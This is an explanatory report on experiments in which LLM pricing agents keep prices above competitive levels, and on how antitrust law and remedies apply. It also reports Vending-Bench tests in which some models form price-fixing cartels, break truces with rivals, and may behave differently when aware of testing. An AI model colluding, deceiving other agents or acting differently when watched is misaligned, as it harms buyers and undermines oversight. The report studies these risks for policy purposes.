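Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, without specifying how, to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In five runs per condition, the average price of two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, or from 57 per cent above the competitive price to 29 per cent below it. Few firms would keep such an instruction, because the new price was barely above cost and would earn each firm about 2 per period on the scale of the main experiment, against 22.3 in competition.

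GPT-5-mini also behaved strangely without the instruction. At a price of 2.31, almost two-thirds of potential customers buy nothing, and each firm earns about 24, barely more than under competition. Two agents with a discount factor of zero priced close to cost even when their prompts didn't mention collusion. The model may take instructions to extremes.

Garra tried milder added text with DeepSeek-V3.1: a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices, with nothing forbidden. The average P1 price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, which removed a little over half of the excess above the competitive price. Six of the seven runs still finished above the competitive price.

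In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues found no reliable improvement from a fixed written ban on collusion. They used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms with different costs choose how much of each of two goods to produce. Firms in this market collude mostly by dividing it, each leaving one good to the other. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, pairing GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with the others.

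The choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole conflict, because GPT-5-mini appears in both the clearest success and the clearest failure. The markets may matter more. A seller that sets a price can obey a ban in an obvious way, by charging less. A firm that makes one good more cheaply than its rival has an ordinary business reason to specialise in it, and to obey the ban it would have to move production into the good it makes less efficiently. The texts also differ. One is a short instruction, one is a warning, and one is a full set of rules. Testing all three in the same market would be the natural way to separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

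Penalties reduced collusion more consistently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested a public set of rules enforced by software, which checked market outcomes for signs of coordination and applied the listed sanctions. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent.

Garra's version reduced the profit figures that the agents saw, without telling them why. The penalty grew with how far and how long prices had been above the competitive level. If both firms hold the monopoly price, Garra's formula eventually takes about 16 of the 33.75 that each earns per period, which leaves them worse off than if they competed. The penalty is very small until prices are about a fifth of the way to the monopoly level. Garra also tried adding a third seller that priced at random between about 1.43 and 1.52, which lowers the competitive price for the two LLM agents to 1.39. The results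 come from seven runs per prompt in each condition:

| Remedy | Average P1 price | Average P2 price | P1 runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The third seller had the largest effect, but it pushed prices below the new competitive level, and a regulator would need to find a real business to fill that role. The penalty doesn't require a new seller, but its formula requires the competitive price. Garra could calculate that price from the simulator's demand formula, but a regulator would have to estimate it.

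## What does it mean for antitrust law and for risks from interacting AI agents?

Suppose two shop owners each ask an LLM to maximise long-run profit, as the simulated firms did. The owners never contact each other, and both shops end up charging more than they would under competition. Their customers are worse off, much as if the owners had fixed prices, but the owners have probably done nothing illegal under US law.

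### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, applies to agreements between separate businesses. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described the requirement as "a meeting of the minds" in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*. A seller that watches a rival's price and decides alone not to undercut it has made no agreement, even if it expects the rival to reason the same way.

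According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), a federal complaint that alleges a conspiracy generally has to include facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. Private plaintiffs would have trouble meeting this requirement when they file a case about two separately run LLM agents, because the agents did act independently.

The lack of human intent behind the high prices matters less than it might seem. Glad explained that prosecutors in a Sherman Act case have to prove that the conduct was intentional, but not that the defendant knew it was a crime, and he warned companies that "the model did it" would not excuse them. But the conduct still has to be an agreement. An owner who knew that an agent was keeping prices high, and welcomed it, would still not have agreed to anything with the rival.

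Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who distinguished four types of algorithmic collusion in 2020. He judged existing enforcement least suited to the autonomous type because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned.

### Merchants acting in good faith

The researchers' policy argument centres on a merchant who does not want to charge more than the competitive price. Such a merchant could easily write a prompt like P1 without suspecting that its wording leads to higher prices than P2's.

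A cautious merchant might ask an LLM whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers or form a cartel. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in October 2024. It answered that it would not, and added that setting prices together with competitors is illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions.

That answer may have been accurate for the question as ChatGPT interpreted it. The pricing agents in the experiment never arranged a deal with anyone either. But it would still mislead a merchant who wanted to know whether prices would be above the competitive level. Rephrasing the question might not help, because Manning, Zhu and Horton, whom the researchers cite, found that LLMs are unreliable at reporting how they would act in different circumstances. The merchant would probably learn more by running the agent against a copy of itself in a simulated market.

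Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer also conjecture that LLMs might learn to keep prices high from public text about collusion, including court cases on price fixing and academic papers such as their own. If so, each new antitrust case would add to the problem. They did not test this idea, and they point out that nobody can yet reliably trace an LLM's output to particular training documents. Such documents could also discourage collusion. ChatGPT had evidently learned in training that price fixing is illegal, possibly from the same texts.

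It isn't obvious what a regulator should do about prompts. In the March 2024 version, the researchers suggested that regulators might need to control the wording of instructions to LLMs. But the most distinctive line in P1 is an instruction not to undermine profitability, and a government could hardly forbid a business to write that. The experiment also can't show which phrase caused the difference between P1 and P2, so a regulator wouldn't know which words to target.

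### How the claims changed, and the dispute over "collusion"

In the March 2024 abstract, Fish and colleagues wrote that LLM pricing agents "autonomously collude" and harm consumers, and that the findings underscored "the need for antitrust regulation". In the August 2026 abstract, they refer to supracompetitive prices and to challenges for "any future regulation", a phrase that leaves open whether governments should regulate at all.

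The researchers made their claims more cautious after the first version came out, even though they had added evidence from the implantation experiment and the GPT-5.2 test. The revision is only partial. The title still contains "collusion", and they still write in the discussion that worries about autonomous collusion apply to LLMs "equally, if not more so" than to earlier algorithms. They also acknowledge that their simple market leaves out much of the complexity of real ones.

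Part of the disagreement is about the word "collusion". Fish and colleagues use a broad definition from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn. Unlike the definition used by Calvano and colleagues, it doesn't require punishment. To a lawyer, collusion usually suggests an agreement, so Martin Bichler and colleagues, who also study pricing algorithms, avoid the word.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's caution about the word "collusion" seems sensible. Under the broad definition, two agents that overprice by mistake are colluding, and a reader who knows the word from news about cartels could easily conclude that the agents had broken the law. "Supracompetitive pricing" is clumsier, but it describes what the experiment measured without implying why prices were high.

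### What US enforcers are pursuing

Most of the algorithmic pricing cases now in US courts concern competitors that use the same software. Lawyers call these hub-and-spoke arrangements, with the software company as the hub and the firms that use its product as the spokes. The outcome usually depends on whether the competing firms also agreed among themselves, which lawyers call the rim.

Courts have reached different results in cases about pricing software, as Glad described. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing case involving the software company Yardi to proceed. Courts in Nevada and New Jersey dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. An appeals court upheld the Nevada ruling in 2025.

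Glad extended this reasoning to LLMs with an example in which two competitors adopt the same pricing model, feed it non-public data about their own prices or capacity, and follow its recommendations. If each firm understood that its data would shape the recommendations the other received, prosecutors could treat the arrangement as an agreement. Glad added that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a general-purpose model could in principle become such a hub. He also stressed that he was not previewing a theory for bringing charges.

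The agents in the pricing experiment did nothing of this kind. The only information each agent had about its rival was the rival's past prices, which any shopper could see, and OpenAI did not train on the agents' queries.

Both firms used GPT-4, which could matter legally. In a 2024 legal brief that Fish and colleagues quote, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that competitors can act together by "jointly delegating" key decisions to a common algorithm. Two shops that separately sign up for the most popular LLM have not jointly delegated anything. A firm would be harder to judge if it chose a model because its rival used it and because pairs of that model were known to keep prices high. In 2023, the law firm Winston & Strawn advised businesses not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might interpret disclosure as communication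 with competitors.

The Justice Department's detection methods also suit conspiracies better than independent agents. Glad emphasised rewards for insiders, and the department paid the first, of one million dollars, in January 2026. He argued that software makes cartels easier to detect because many engineers and managers know how it works and every query leaves a log. But if pricing agents kept prices high without any agreement between firms, an engineer would have no secret deal to report. The logs might well contain notes about avoiding a price war, but a firm's private plan to avoid one is not an agreement with its rival.

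### RealPage and California's new law

The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement that the Justice Department filed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using landlords' non-public data to set competitors' rents, and may train its models on this data only once it is at least 12 months old. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

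The settlement binds RealPage, not users of LLMs in general, and its data limits would not cover the experiment's agents. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts only non-public information, and it treats advertised rents as public. A landlord's own LLM agent that set rents in response to competitors' advertised rents would therefore be using data that the settlement does not restrict.

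Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, likewise alleging that landlords had colluded through a shared product. A court has approved settlements worth almost $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. The definition covers any method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. Two shops whose agents run on the same LLM and read each other's prices might well meet this definition. But the shops would break the new rule only if they also conspired or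 used coercion, so it doesn't cover agents that act independently.

An earlier, stricter draft would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, according to Morgan Lewis. Even that ban would not have covered the experiment's agents, because they used only public prices.

One part of the law could still affect firms that use LLM agents independently. A complaint under California's Cartwright Act now only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Customers who noticed that two shops' LLM agents were keeping prices high might get past the first stage of a lawsuit more easily in California than in federal court, though they would still have to prove a conspiracy to win.

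Closing the gap completely would mean judging prices or algorithms directly, regardless of whether anyone agreed to anything. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer cite early work in computer science on detecting collusive-like behaviour from the prices algorithms set. Such tests would have to distinguish a punishment from an ordinary response to a rival's price cut, which proved difficult even with complete records of a simulated market. Another approach is to redesign the marketplace. Johnson and colleagues have studied how an online platform could limit the harm from Q-learning sellers, though LLM agents might respond differently.

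### When every agent serves its own user

The experiment also illustrates a risk that doesn't depend on antitrust law. Each agent roughly followed its user's instruction to earn a good long-run profit, but the harm fell on buyers, who gave no instructions to either agent.

The size of that harm follows from the demand model. Economists measure what buyers gain from a market by consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With prices on the common scale, consumer surplus per period is

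$$CS = \beta\mu\,\ln\left(\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}\right).$$

Consumer surplus is about 71.5 when both firms charge the competitive price and 32.7 when both charge the monopoly price. Buyers lose about 39 per period, while the firms gain about 23 combined. The difference is lost to both sides, mostly because some sales no longer happen. If both firms charged the average price under P2, buyers would lose roughly 20 and the firms would gain roughly 16 combined.

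A developer who tested each agent alone would not find this problem. GPT-4 did very well in the single-seller test, which a developer might reasonably have taken as evidence that it was ready for use. Making the agents more faithful to their users would not help either, because the users' goals conflict with the buyers' interests. An agent that kept prices low for buyers would be working against its user.

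### Agents that can send messages

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has run tests in which agents could communicate in ways other than through their prices. Fish and colleagues cite one of these tests as a sign that the problem could be worse in practice. In the company's Vending-Bench, an LLM runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In the Arena version, several LLMs manage competing machines at the same location.

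Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena in the February 2026 results. Later models did not follow a steady trend. In May, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to join a competitor in raising prices, writing that it was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes such refusals to fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. In June, however, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

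In a test published in summer 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete for a simulated year and let them email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 recognised at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed setting price floors and splitting up the products. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

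Messages made it easy for the agents to propose a cartel but also let them deceive each other, so the number of cartels doesn't measure how much more customers paid. A price floor that one seller abandons within days may cost buyers less than a steady high price that nobody discussed. Vending-Bench also differs from the pricing experiment in many ways besides email, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of messaging.

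The models were aware of being in a simulation, which makes the results harder to apply to real markets. Andon Labs observed that a model can excuse bad behaviour if it believes that no real people are affected. But Opus 4.8 reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain, so the same awareness could make a model behave better in the test than outside it.

Open messaging might bring the conduct closer to what the law already covers. Glad cited a 2023 article by Asil and Wollmann, who concluded that criminal liability was probable if an AI tool communicated with a competitor's pricing manager. Glad also discussed agents that coordinate with other agents, but in his example a human conspirator deploys them for that purpose. Liability is less clear if two agents make a deal by email and neither owner knows, though the emails would at least be evidence of a deal. Agents that only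 set prices look less alarming than a cartel but would be harder to prosecute.

### Reception and use in real markets

Fish and colleagues have presented the paper to the European Commission's competition directorate and at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US economics research organisation. It also appears as a one-page abstract at the 2026 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, a leading meeting for research that combines the two fields.

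The paper's clearest influence on other researchers is that Garra, Lee, and Tran and Yu reused its design. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. Glad devoted a third of his speech's agenda to AI as the hub of a pricing arrangement, but he did not cite the experiment, and his main example was a shared model with shared data.

There is still little evidence about the real use of LLMs in pricing. In the March 2024 version, Fish and colleagues cited reporting that some Amazon sellers were automating decisions with LLMs, sometimes without monitoring the results. In the latest version, they point to AI pricing at the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and at Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. An airline's pricing system may have little in common with a general-purpose LLM that follows a one-paragraph prompt. A marketplace that offered the same pricing model to all its sellers would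 be closer to the shared tools that enforcers already target.

None of these examples is evidence of collusion. A firm may adopt AI pricing to respond faster to demand or to save staff time, and its prices could fall as a result. To tell whether competition has weakened, economists would need to know which competing firms adopted LLM pricing and when, and compare their prices and costs before and after. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied pricing algorithms in the German petrol market, where detailed price records are available. Firms need not disclose that they use an LLM to set prices, so even identifying which ones do could be difficult.
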